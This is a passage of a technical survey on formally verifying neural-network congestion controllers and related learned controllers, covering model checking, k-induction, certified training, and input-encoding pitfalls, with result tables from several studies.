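Model checking is a branch of formal verification that treats a system as a set of states with possible steps between them. Eliyahu and colleagues apply it to learned controllers using three definitions:

- A state *x* is a possible input vector.
- The condition *I*(*x*) is true if the system can start in state *x*. For Aurora it is true of every state, because a route change or a new competing sender can put a connection in almost any condition.
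- The transition relation *T*(*x*, *x*′) is true if *x*′ can come directly after *x*. The neural network computes an action from *x*, the network responds, and the new measurements produce *x*′.

The transition relation contains the proof's model of the environment. A state can usually have several successors, because the action alone doesn't determine the network's response. For Aurora, the relation mostly keeps the history consistent between steps. Each input vector holds ten intervals of history, so two consecutive vectors share nine of them, shifted by one place. The model includes no link capacity or queue, so the newest measurements are largely unconstrained.

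An over-approximation is a transition relation that permits every step the real system can take, and possibly some that it can't. Proofs that use it remain valid for the real system, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it contains a step the system can't take.

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. A condition *B*(*x*) defines the bad states, and a run violates the property if it reaches one. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and *G*(*x*) defines the good states. No finite run can violate a liveness property, because a good state might still come later. But a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one can repeat that loop forever, and Eliyahu and colleagues look for violations of this kind. They note that a run could also continue forever without repeating a state or reaching a good one, which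 their method can't detect.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks only at runs of *k* states. For a safety property, it asks whether states *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ exist such that

*I*(*x*₁) and *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) and … and *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) and (*B*(*x*₁) or … or *B*(*x*ₖ)).

For a liveness property, the last part changes. No state in the run may be good, and the final state must equal an earlier one:

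*I*(*x*₁) and *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) and … and *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) and not *G*(*x*₁) and … and not *G*(*x*ₖ) and (*x*ₖ = *x*₁ or … or *x*ₖ = *x*ₖ₋₁).

A neural network verifier can answer these questions if they are written as an ordinary verification query. To write them this way, the tool treats *k* copies of the policy as one larger neural network. The first copy receives *x*₁, the second *x*₂, and so on. The input condition *P* requires *x*₁ to be an initial state and each later state to be a possible successor of the one before it, given the action that the previous copy computed. The output condition *Q* describes the violation. An UNSAT answer rules out violations within *k* states, but not violations that need more than *k*.

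Verifying *k* copies of a network with *n* neurons each can require checking up to 2ᵏⁿ cases, compared with 2ⁿ for a single copy. Eight copies of Aurora have 384 neurons in total, which allow more than 10¹¹⁵ cases. The overlap between input histories helps, because eight consecutive input vectors contain only 51 different measurements, instead of the 240 that eight separate vectors would contain.

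### Verily and whiRL

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) introduced this method for controllers trained by reinforcement learning in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, with a tool named Verily. In one case study, they checked whether Custard, a learned congestion controller by the team that later built Aurora, could get stuck at a rate below capacity when it was the only sender on a link. In a stuck state, all past intervals are identical, no packets are missing, and the neural network leaves the rate unchanged, so its next input vector is the same. Verily took about a minute to show that no such state exists. This rules out a constant rate that is too low, but not a rate that alternates between two low values.

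Verily also found faults in Pensieve. Pensieve should choose the highest bitrate when one chunk is left to download, the buffer is well filled, and earlier chunks downloaded quickly at high quality. It didn't always do so, and in 55 of the counterexamples it chose the lowest bitrate.

All of Verily's experiments used *k* = 2. Eliyahu and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the Verily paper, later acknowledged that checking paths and loops this short amounts to checking a single decision. Their tool, whiRL, extended the method to longer runs in 2021. They tested four requirements on Aurora. In these requirements, "excellent conditions" means minimal, steady delay and no loss, as defined earlier. "Heavy loss" means a sending ratio of at least 2 in every interval, with the same low delay.

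| Conditions | Requirement | Type | whiRL's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | the rate eventually changes | liveness | no counterexample up to *k* = 10 |
| Excellent | the rate eventually rises | liveness | counterexample at *k* = 2 |
| Heavy loss | the rate falls at the next decision | safety | counterexample at *k* = 1 |
| Heavy loss | the rate eventually falls | liveness | no counterexample up to *k* = 8, then timeouts |

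The most serious counterexample shows that on an excellent link, when its rate should rise, Aurora can keep lowering the rate until it reaches the minimum and stay there. This can happen because the input vector doesn't include the sending rate. A link with spare capacity has low delay and no loss however slowly the sender transmits, so the neural network can receive the same input after each cut and make the same cut again. A single cut would do little harm, but an output of −1 each time, for example, would halve the rate within 29 decisions.

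In the counterexample for heavy loss, Aurora leaves its rate unchanged although the loss is high and fluctuating. A single state is enough to show this violation. Every Aurora state is an initial state, so any safety property of this model can be checked with a query about a single decision.

For the requirement that the rate eventually falls under heavy loss, verification time grew quickly with *k*. The queries took seconds for *k* up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. For *k* = 9 and *k* = 10, whiRL reached its 24-hour limit without an answer. These times come from a single processor thread and a 2021 verifier, so today's tools could probably go further, but each extra step still adds another copy of the neural network to the query.

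Pensieve's input vector includes the number of chunks left in the video, which goes down with every download, so no state can repeat. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore used bounded liveness instead, which drops the loop requirement and checks only whether a run can go from some chosen point up to step *k* without a good state. They started each run with one chunk already downloaded at the default bitrate.

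When every chunk downloads faster than it plays, Pensieve should eventually leave the lowest bitrate. whiRL found a violation for every *k* from 2 to 8. At *k* = 8, Pensieve downloads every chunk of a 36-second video after the first at the lowest bitrate. When downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty, whiRL found no run in which Pensieve keeps choosing a bitrate above the lowest. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward explains the difference, because it penalises frozen video heavily. A bounded result can cover every decision for a short video, because the run ends, but a congestion controller's run has no natural limit.

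### k-induction

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) addressed runs of unlimited length with whiRL 2.0. Its main method, k-induction, extends the mathematical induction used to prove statements about all whole numbers.

The proof of a safety property has two parts. Bounded model checking first shows that no run reaches a bad state within its first *k* states. A second query checks whether *k* consecutive safe states, starting anywhere, can lead directly to a bad one. If they can't, the system can never make its first step into a bad state, so the property always holds. If they can, the result may be inconclusive, because the sequence might begin in a state that no real run reaches. Increasing *k* rules out more of these sequences.

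For a liveness property, the query asks whether *k* states exist such that

*T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) and … and *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) and not *G*(*x*₁) and … and not *G*(*x*ₖ).

Unlike the bounded query, this one lets the run start in any state and doesn't require it to form a loop. If the answer is UNSAT, any *k* consecutive states include a good one, so good states keep occurring however long the run lasts. In the toy example, no 16 consecutive states can all have *r* between 2 and 3, so the query is UNSAT at *k* = 16.

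whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. It uses bounded model checking to look for a counterexample and k-induction to look for a proof, and if neither succeeds, it increases *k* by one.

With *k* = 5, whiRL 2.0 proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss. This took about 4.5 hours, whereas the earlier tool had run for 24 hours at *k* = 9 without an answer. The proof shows that, as long as the heavy loss continues, any five consecutive decisions include at least one cut. It doesn't establish how large the cut is, and Aurora could raise its rate in the other four decisions, so the property doesn't guarantee that the rate falls overall. The toy controller's property does guarantee a fall, down to twice capacity, because it limits the size of every decision.

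Amir and colleagues also report a proof, at *k* = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions. This can't be true of the same neural network and model as the earlier counterexample, in which Aurora keeps cutting its rate under those conditions. They present their two Aurora proofs as settling the liveness properties that whiRL had left open, but the open property for excellent conditions was that the rate eventually *changes*. Their conference slides list eventual change and eventual increase as separate properties. The most likely explanation is that whiRL 2.0 proved eventual change and the paper misstates the result, although its appendix repeats the claim of eventual increase. The team may instead have verified a differently trained copy of Aurora.

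A proof that an Aurora sender will eventually change its rate gives an operator little reassurance. A sender that keeps cutting its rate on an excellent link satisfies this property, because each cut is a change. It would violate the property only after reaching its minimum rate, which the model doesn't represent.

The reported result is that Pensieve lowers its bitrate when downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty. The formal statement in the appendix is weaker, since it only rules out the highest of the six bitrates. It covers download times from 4 to 15 seconds in 0.1-second steps, and each query uses the same download time for all eight past downloads. The proof used *k* = 1, so it covers a single decision and applies at every step.

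### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds in every initial state and that every transition preserves. If no bad state satisfies it, the system can never reach a bad state. Amir and colleagues describe such an invariant as splitting the states into two groups, where the first contains the initial states, the second contains the bad states, and no transition goes from the first group to the second.

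One invariant of the toy controller is that once the rate has come down to twice capacity, it never exceeds that level again. With steady delay, *h*₂ is at most 0.6, so *y* is at most 0.3 − (*r* − 1). This can be positive only when *r* is below 1.3, and the rate then rises by at most 0.75 percent, to less than 1.31 times capacity. When *r* is 1.3 or more, the rate stays the same or falls, so no decision can take the rate from below twice capacity to above it. Together with the earlier argument, this shows that a sender starting at three times capacity comes down to twice capacity within 24 decisions and never goes back above it.

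Finding an invariant is usually much harder than checking one, and no algorithm can do it for every system. whiRL 2.0 simplifies the task by having the user choose the form of the invariant, then uses binary search to find the number that goes in it. For example, the tool can limit how much Aurora lowers its sending rate when network conditions are excellent, which it sometimes does. It searches for the smallest limit it can prove, halving the remaining range with each query. Another search finds how much packet loss is enough to guarantee that Aurora slows down.

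These results bound single decisions, since the queries contain no transitions, but they hold throughout a run because they hold in every state that meets the stated conditions. They also revealed a difference between copies of Aurora that Amir and colleagues had trained on the same data until they earned similar rewards. In some copies, failures to slow down depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent sending ratios, while in others they depended on the sending ratios themselves. Similar rewards in training therefore don't mean that two copies will behave alike under unfamiliar conditions.

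### Conflicting results for DeepRM

The job scheduler DeepRM appears in all three studies. In the test set-up, a cluster has 10 units each of processor capacity and memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs all 10 units of each for 20 steps. DeepRM should start a job when resources are free and wait when they aren't.

Eliyahu and colleagues contradict themselves about which requirement whiRL proved. They report a proof of their first property, which concerns five small jobs waiting while half the resources are in use. But they then describe the proven property as the one about one large job and an empty cluster, for which they had just reported a counterexample. The table follows the numbering in their list of properties.

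| Resources in use | Jobs waiting | Required action | Verily | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half | five small | start a job | violated | proved | proved |
| none | one large | start the job | proved | violated | not covered |
| all | five small | wait | violated | violated | violated in every case |
| all | five large | wait | violated | violated | violated in every case |

The last column follows from one general result. Amir and colleagues proved that when the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, whatever resources are in use. This supports the numbered version of whiRL's result. The mistaken description matches what Verily had proved, so it may be left over from that earlier paper. Verily's results can still be correct, because Kazak and colleagues tested the released DeepRM model for Verily, whereas Eliyahu and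 colleagues trained a new variant for whiRL.

The one successful proof was that DeepRM starts a job when half the resources are free, but the general result is that it would do the same if none were. whiRL 2.0 obtained the general result by abstraction, which lets the inputs for resource use take any value. If a property still holds under abstraction, the decision it describes doesn't depend on those inputs.

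### Work since 2021

Later work on network controllers has mostly avoided long chains of controller copies. Zangooei and colleagues returned to single decisions and widened the range of inputs. Hè and colleagues kept the sequences but replaced proof with search. A second learning system varies the network conditions step by step to find those where the controller's regret is greatest. This system runs the controller in its training environment, so it doesn't need a transition relation.

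The search comes with a guarantee of its own. If *R* is the controller's true performance gap in a scenario, then

*R*(scenario found) ≥ largest possible *R* − ε − δ,

where ε measures how far the search falls short of its best possible result, and δ is the error from comparing against hand-designed algorithms instead of a perfect one. The failure found is therefore a minimum for how bad the worst case can be. To turn it into a maximum, an operator would need to know ε and δ, and a search by reinforcement learning doesn't normally reveal how close it came to the optimum. Bounded model checking has the opposite strength, because an UNSAT answer rules out every violation up to length *k* that the model allows.

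Researchers in control engineering have continued to work on proofs over many steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch-and-bound over a fixed number of time steps to systems in which a neural network repeatedly controls a physical process. This limit is common among verifiers that compute a region containing every state the system could be in after each step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug dosing, explains that the approximation errors build up from one step to the next, which prevents these verifiers from giving guarantees for unlimited time.

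Induction avoids this build-up because it examines only a short stretch at a time. In control engineering it often takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state. Unsafe states have numbers above a threshold, initial states have numbers below it, and no step crosses from below to above. For the toy controller, the rate divided by the capacity is such a function, with a threshold of 2. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a version that looks several steps ahead, as k-induction does, and states that a suitable function exists exactly when the system is safe. Finding that function is difficult. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a second neural network on sample runs to serve as the certificate, then using a solver to check it against the full model.

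*Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE, a method in which engineers first prove that a whole set of control actions is safe for unlimited time, then derive from that proof a condition on single decisions. The guarantee then covers any neural network that meets this condition, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

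All of these proofs need a mathematical model of the process being controlled. Engineers can write equations for an aircraft's motion, but Hè and colleagues point out that an explicit model of packet-level behaviour is rarely available for a production network.

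## Training and selecting controllers to satisfy a stated property

When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers know the controller violates the property, but they still need a controller that satisfies it. They can build the property into the training goal, retrain the controller on the counterexample, or train many copies and choose among them.

*Canopy*, first posted as C3, builds the property into training by using a verifier to supply part of the reward. It starts from Orca, a congestion controller that pairs a neural network with code inside Linux.

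### Orca's congestion window

Orca controls a congestion window, which is the number of packets a sender may have in transit before acknowledgements come back. CUBIC, the Linux default, adjusts this window as acknowledgements arrive. At longer intervals, the neural network reads recent measurements and outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, and Orca sets the window to

*W* = 4ᵃ × *W*(CUBIC).

An output *a* of 0 keeps CUBIC's window, 1 multiplies it by four, and −1 cuts it to a quarter. One could infer little about congestion from a bound on *a* alone, because the final window also depends on what CUBIC has just done. The C3 properties therefore concern the final window.

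The performance property has two parts. It uses the queueing delay, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and compares the new window *W*ᵢ with the previous one:

- If the delay was between *p* and 1 at each of the last *k* steps, then *W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁ ≤ 0.
- If the delay was between 0 and *q* at each of the last *k* steps, then *W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁ ≥ 0.

The developers set *p* to 0.75 and *q* to 0.25, and the property places no restriction on the delays in between. A separate robustness property limits the effect of measurement noise. If π(*s*) is the window chosen in state *s*, then for every η between −μ and μ,

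|π(*s*(1 + η)) − π(*s*)| ≤ ε × π(*s*).

With μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a 5 percent error in the measured queueing delay may change the window by at most 1 percent.

A window that never changes satisfies both properties, so the ordinary reward still has to make the controller useful.

### From bounds to a reward

C3 checks the property during training with an abstract interpreter, a program that performs a calculation on ranges instead of single numbers. For the high-delay part of the performance property, each training step works like this:

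1. The interpreter takes the current input vector and replaces the recent queueing delays with the range from 0.75 to 1. The other inputs keep their measured values.
2. It cuts the resulting box into five smaller ones, since interval propagation gives tighter bounds on smaller boxes.
3. It carries each box through the neural network and then through Orca's formula, using CUBIC's current window. The result is a range that contains every window the controller could choose for inputs in that box.
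4. It subtracts the previous window and works out what share of the remaining range the property allows.

Suppose CUBIC's window is 100 packets, the previous window was 110, and the interpreter bounds *a* between −0.1 and 0.1. The new window is then between 87 and 115 packets, a change of between −23 and +5. The property allows only changes of zero or less, which make up 23/28 of this range, so the score is 0.82. A higher score is better, even though the developers call it a distance.

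The low-delay part gets a score in the same way, and the average of the two is the verifier's reward. Training then maximises the expected total of

(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verifier's reward,

where λ sets the balance. The best version used λ = 0.25.

Partial scores matter because a plain pass or fail would give the learning algorithm very little information. But any range that is entirely forbidden scores zero, so among such ranges the score can't distinguish a near miss from a gross violation. For example, ranges of +1 to +5 packets and +100 to +500 packets both score zero.

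The general technique, called certified training, predates its use in congestion control. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained a second neural network alongside the first to compute a bound on the largest violation, and added that bound to the training loss. Li and colleagues describe a more direct form in which the verifier's bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so training can adjust the weights to improve it. C3 instead adds the score to the reward and leaves Orca's reinforcement learning algorithm otherwise unchanged.

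The extra checking slowed training from 29.6 epochs per second to 6.2. Using a single box was faster, but the looser bounds produced a controller whose 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as high.

### Results for C3

The developers tested C3 on emulated links that replayed 22 records of changing capacity. Eighteen were synthetic, with sudden and frequent changes, and four came from real networks, including commercial mobile ones. At every decision, the developers divided the property's input range into 50 boxes and counted how many the interpreter could certify. The table gives the averages across the two kinds of record and two buffer sizes.

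| Part of the performance property | Boxes certified, Orca | Boxes certified, C3 | Decisions with all 50 boxes certified, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: do not raise the window | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% |
| Low delay: do not lower the window | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% |

The interpreter certified all 50 boxes at 44 to 70 percent of decisions for a version trained on the robustness property, and at under 5 percent for Orca.

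On links with shallow buffers, C3's 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38 percent lower than Orca's and 13 to 47 percent lower than CUBIC's. On links with buffers five times as large, it was 29 to 78 percent lower than Orca's and 57 to 84 percent lower than CUBIC's. C3 also used 2 to 7 percentage points more of the available capacity than Vegas, an older hand-designed algorithm that responds to delay.

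Lower delay sometimes came with lower throughput. On the real-network records with large buffers, C3 used 7.5 percent less capacity than Orca because it waited for the queue to drain almost completely before responding. Raising λ to 0.5 cut delay by a further 32 percent but reduced utilisation by 8.2 percent.

Further training on the ordinary reward may not fix a violation. During Orca's training, its score on the property fell as this reward rose. The algorithm improved at its stated goal partly by moving away from behaviour that the developers wanted but had not included in the reward.

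### What the certificates cover

C3's certificates support a narrower claim than *Canopy*'s description of its controllers as reliable in the worst case. Training rewards the controller for satisfying the property but does not force it to, and at least one box remained uncertified at a third to a half of high-delay decisions.

Interval bounds can be too wide, so an uncertified box may not contain a violation. Training against these bounds also tends to produce a neural network that is easier to bound, so some of the difference in certified boxes between C3 and Orca may reflect tighter bounds and not better decisions. A test with actual noise avoids this problem. When the developers added random errors of up to 5 percent to the measured delay, Orca's utilisation fell by as much as 18 percent and C3's by at most 2 percent.

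Each certificate also applies to only one decision. It covers a range of queueing delays, with the other inputs and CUBIC's window fixed at their values for that decision, so it gives no guarantee about the next decision, when those values will have changed. Some of the certified combinations of values may also be impossible. Hè and colleagues make this point about Sage, whose 69 measurements are physically linked, so changing some of them independently can describe a state that no real queue could produce.

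The certificates also don't cover sequences of decisions. A controller that keeps its window constant while the queue stays full satisfies the high-delay requirement at every step, yet the delay never falls. C3 can't rule this out because it has no model of how the network responds. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a model of the system to train a controller that enlarges a region of states the system never leaves, then verifies the result with alpha-beta-CROWN. This method requires equations for the system and bounds on outside disturbances.

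A complete verifier could at least remove the uncertainty caused by loose bounds. Orca's neural network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, so current tools can probably verify a single decision. An engineer could use certified training to produce a controller that is likely to pass, then run the verifier on the trained controller over the full range of every input.

### Retraining on counterexamples

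In counterexample-guided training, a verifier searches for an input that violates the property, a learner trains on that input, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that no violation remains. The process may never finish, but if it does, the engineer has a proof for the whole region, whereas C3 certifies only a share of the boxes.

In supervised learning, an engineer can usually add a counterexample to the training data with its correct answer. Reinforcement learning has no such answers, so the engineer has to penalise the bad action or build a scenario in which the controller receives that input.

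Repairing a controller's behavior on one input can break it on others, as the toy controller from earlier shows. It computes *y* = −ReLU(*r* − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(10*g* + 0.5), and at *r* = 2 and *g* = 0.2 it speeds up with *y* = 0.25, even though half the packets are missing. Lowering the constant 0.5 inside the second ReLU to −0.1 fixes this, since *y* becomes −1 + 0.95 = −0.05. But on a healthy link, where *r* = 1 and *g* is between −0.01 and 0.01, both ReLUs now return zero, so the sender never speeds up. The original controller provably did speed up under these conditions.

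Instead, reducing the output weight from 0.5 to 0.3 avoids the problem. It gives *y* = −0.25 at the counterexample and keeps *y* between 0.12 and 0.18 on the healthy link, so the sender still speeds up, but more slowly. Training on the counterexample alone gives no reason to prefer this repair, because both repairs remove the violation. A real controller has thousands of weights that each affect the output for many inputs, so no one can work out a repair's side effects by hand.

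Hè and colleagues saw the same effect in Sage. They fine-tuned it on difficult scenarios, including the occasional packet loss that had made its throughput collapse. This recovered only part of the lost throughput and made Sage worse on the normal benchmarks where it had done well. *SoundnessBench* (2024), which trains neural networks with deliberately planted counterexamples to test verifiers, reports a related problem. Training against a new input change often made the model fail on earlier ones, and training had trouble converging when it used only the newest changes. The planted faults make this case unusually hard, but the result is still a good reason to keep old counterexamples in the training set.

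Li and colleagues consider it difficult to train an easily verified model using counterexamples alone. Each counterexample corrects the model at only one input, whereas certified training uses bounds that cover a whole region. In their drone example, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. A drone is a physical system with known equations, so the gain for a congestion controller could be quite different.

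After repairing a controller by any method, engineers have to repeat the performance tests and every verification query, including those for properties the repair was not supposed to affect.

### Choosing among trained copies

The whiRL 2.0 tests on Aurora showed that copies with similar rewards can differ on unfamiliar inputs, because the initial weights and the order of the training examples are random. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) used these differences to choose among copies. They hypothesized that good decisions tend to resemble one another, while bad decisions can go wrong in many ways. If so, a copy that agrees with the others on unfamiliar inputs is more likely to be good.

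They measured disagreement over every input in a chosen range *X*. For two policies *N*₁ and *N*₂, it is the smallest number α such that

|*N*₁(*x*) − *N*₂(*x*)| ≤ α for every *x* in *X*.

A verifier can find α by binary search. To compare the original toy controller with the faulty repair whose constant is −0.1, for *g* from −0.1 to 0.1, the verifier first checks whether their outputs can differ by 0.5 or more. This check returns UNSAT, and repeating it returns SAT for 0.25, then UNSAT for 0.375 and 0.3125. These four queries place α between 0.25 and 0.3125; its exact value is 0.3.

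Each policy's score is its average disagreement with the others. The procedure discards the quarter of the policies with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal or it reaches a set number of rounds.

For the Aurora experiment, the researchers trained more than 100 copies and picked 16 that did well under training conditions, where the sender starts at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. They then tested these copies on links with very small buffers and a starting rate of 2 to 8 times capacity, which causes extreme packet loss. Nine of the 16 did badly. The selection procedure, which had no access to these test results, discarded all nine, starting with the four worst, and kept three of the seven good ones, including the best.

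Three policies picked at random would all be good only one time in 16, so luck is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. The same procedure also worked on a standard cart-balancing task, where only five of 16 policies were good and all three survivors were good. The chance of picking three good policies at random there was one in 56.

Good policies agreed with each other only in comparison with bad ones. Among the Aurora policies that the procedure discarded, pairs of good ones could still differ by 20.7 on average, compared with 26.2 for pairs of bad ones. Under Aurora's update rule, a difference of 20 is enough for one policy to hold its rate while the other raises it by half. With longer training episodes, the gap was much wider, at 9.3 for good pairs and 25.3 for bad ones.

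The Aurora selection took 24,000 verification queries, and all but 12 finished within 12 hours. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, tested whether a search that needs less computation would be enough. A simple gradient search, which follows the slope of the difference between two policies, found the same maximum disagreement as the verifier for 70 of the 120 Aurora pairs, and a stronger version did so for 104. With either search, a bad policy remained under only one of the three rules they tried for discarding policies. For the copies with longer training episodes, the simple search removed every bad policy under all three rules. The cart-balancing task needed a different gradient search, which left at least one bad policy under every rule. The case for exact verification is therefore weaker for Aurora than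 for the benchmarks as a whole.

The method does not prove that the surviving policies satisfy any requirement. They might agree because they share a fault, especially since they all trained in the same simulator. If that simulator leaves out timing noise, as Aurora's original one did, none of the policies has trained with it, and comparing them may not reveal the problem.

When engineers can state the property they want, checking each copy of the controller against it and keeping those that pass is more direct than selecting by disagreement. For a property of a single decision, this might take one query per copy. Selection by disagreement is more useful when nobody can say what the correct action is, because engineers only have to supply the range of inputs over which to compare the policies.

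## Translating a requirement into the numbers the controller receives

An operator's requirements are about packets, links and delays, but a verifier works on the numbers in the input vector. Someone has to translate the requirements into those numbers, and if they make a mistake, a proof can be correct without showing that the requirements are met.

### From measurements to a proof about the whole program

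A learned controller has three parts. The encoder *e* turns raw measurements *m* into the input vector, the neural network *N* turns the input vector into an output, and the decoder *u* turns the output into an action, such as a new sending rate. The controller therefore responds to *m* with the action *u*(*N*(*e*(*m*))).

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, list three statements that together carry a property of the neural network over to the whole program. For the toy congestion controller from earlier, they are:

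1. The neural network's output is −0.7 or lower whenever the sending ratio *r* is between 2 and 3 and the latency gradient *g* is between −0.01 and 0.01.
2. If a neural network satisfies statement 1, then a sender using it with this encoder and decoder divides its rate by at least 1.0175 whenever half to two thirds of its packets are missing and delay is steady.
3. If a sender behaves as statement 2 describes, then it comes down from three times the link's capacity to twice the capacity within 24 decisions.

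A neural network verifier proves only statement 1. Statement 2 depends on the encoder correctly computing packets sent divided by packets delivered, and on the decoder correctly applying Aurora's rule for changing the rate. Proving statement 3 requires a model of the link.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difficulty of proving statement 2 the embedding gap. Neural network verifiers can't reason about arbitrary encoder code. Interactive theorem provers, which check proofs that people write with the computer's help, can reason about it but struggle with large neural networks. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) report in *Vehicle* that the largest network verified entirely in a theorem prover has a few hundred neurons. Aurora would fit within that limit, but the larger version of Pensieve, with about 103,000 parameters, would not.

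Suppose the toy controller's deployed encoder divides *r* by 10, perhaps because an engineer rescaled the inputs for a different version of the neural network. Under heavy loss, the true ratio is between 2 and 3, but the neural network receives a value between 0.2 and 0.3. This makes *r* − 1 negative, so *h*₁ is 0. With steady delay, *h*₂ is still between 0.4 and 0.6, so *y* is between 0.2 and 0.3, and the sender speeds up while losing at least half its packets.

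Statement 1 is still true, because the neural network slows the sender down when it receives a ratio between 2 and 3. With this encoder, it receives such a ratio only when the true ratio is between 20 and 30, meaning at least 95 percent of the packets are missing.

### One specification for three tools

Without a common language, engineers have to write the same requirement separately for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, then judge by eye whether the three versions agree. Vehicle is a specification language whose compiler produces all three from one text. The user writes the requirement in physical units and includes the encoder as a formula.

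Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated car that must stay on a road 6 units wide in a changing crosswind. The controller receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre. A reading can be wrong by up to 0.25, so a car that is still on the road can produce readings from −3.25 to 3.25. The encoder scales each reading *x* to (*x* + 4)/8. The requirement is that the controller's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, stays between −1.25 and 1.25.

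Vehicle rewrites this in the neural network's own units. Both inputs now range from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the verifier has to check whether the output plus 16 times the first input minus 8 times the second can reach 5.25 or fall to 2.75. A road engineer could check the original requirement but would have trouble recognising this version. The compiler produces:

- a loss function for training, which measures how far the neural network is from meeting the requirement;
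- queries for the verifier Marabou;
- a statement for the theorem prover Agda, where the researchers used it to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step.

Training with the loss function doesn't guarantee that the neural network meets the requirement, so the queries are still necessary. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and for Marabou are correct, but they didn't prove that the translation into Agda itself is correct.

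Agda also accepts Marabou's answer without checking a proof of it. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the neural network and data files, so the Agda proof fails if somebody changes one of them. This protects against reusing an old proof for a retrained network. But it doesn't establish that the deployed controller uses those files, or that its encoder matches the formula in the specification. Vehicle also assumes exact real-number arithmetic, whereas deployed code rounds numbers.

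The drug-dosing study *Vancomycert* had a smaller translation problem. Its requirement allows the drug concentration to equal the safe limit, so a violation means a concentration strictly above it, and Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. The researchers split the requirement in two. When the concentration is at most 99 percent of the limit, the predicted concentration must stay strictly below the limit. When it is in the last 1 percent, the dose must be small enough for the proof to count it as zero. The decoder then has a new requirement to give no dose in that case.

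Cordeiro and colleagues criticised VNN-LIB, the standard query format, for having no formally defined syntax or meaning, which left the interpretation of a query partly to convention. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) addresses this with definitions formalised in Agda.

### How encoders go wrong

Someone has to choose the limits used to scale a controller's inputs. CMARS, which allocates radio spectrum, scales every input to between 0 and 1 using expected operating limits. If demand exceeds its expected maximum, an encoder without clipping produces a number above 1, which is not covered by a proof that assumes inputs between 0 and 1. An encoder that clips the number to 1 keeps it within the proof's range, but the neural network then receives the same value whether demand is at its expected maximum or far above it.

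Clipping can also prevent behaviour that a proof established. If the toy encoder limits *r* to 1.2, the controller receives the same value for any loss of one packet in six or more. Then *h*₁ is 0.2, *y* is between 0 and 0.1, and the sender never slows down. An interval with no acknowledgements is worse, because calculating the sending ratio would require dividing by zero, so the encoder has to substitute some number. If it substitutes 1, the controller receives the same ratio as when no packets are lost.

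Definitions can differ even between papers on the same controller. Jay and colleagues define Aurora's sending ratio as packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, while Zangooei and colleagues describe the input as packets acknowledged divided by packets sent. Either definition works if the encoder, the training and the property all use the same one. But one property Zangooei and colleagues checked requires that Aurora not slow down in response to a rise in this input. Under Jay and colleagues' definition, a rise means more loss, so the property would wrongly forbid Aurora from slowing down in response to loss.

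#### Running minimums

Aurora's latency ratio compares the current delay with the lowest average delay seen so far on the connection, so the same delay can give different ratios depending on when the connection began. Suppose a path has a delay of 20 milliseconds, and a queue kept up by other senders adds another 20. A new connection measures 40 milliseconds from the start and takes that as its minimum. If no packets are lost, its latency ratio is 1 and its latency gradient is 0, which counts as "excellent conditions" in the whiRL study by Eliyahu and colleagues. A proof that Aurora raises its rate under those conditions would also prove that it adds to this queue.

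The opposite error occurs when the route changes. If the delay rises from 20 to 40 milliseconds because the new path is longer, the latency ratio stays at 2 for the rest of the connection, even with no queue.

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, tested how much errors in the minimum round-trip time matter. They trained an adversarial program to distort the value each controller received, within a fixed limit at every step, so that link use would fall without queueing delay also falling. The table shows the average share of capacity used on 14 emulated links with changing capacity. Canopy is the controller described earlier as C3, and Vegas and BBR are hand-designed.

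| Controller | No distortion | Up to 5% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| Orca | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% |

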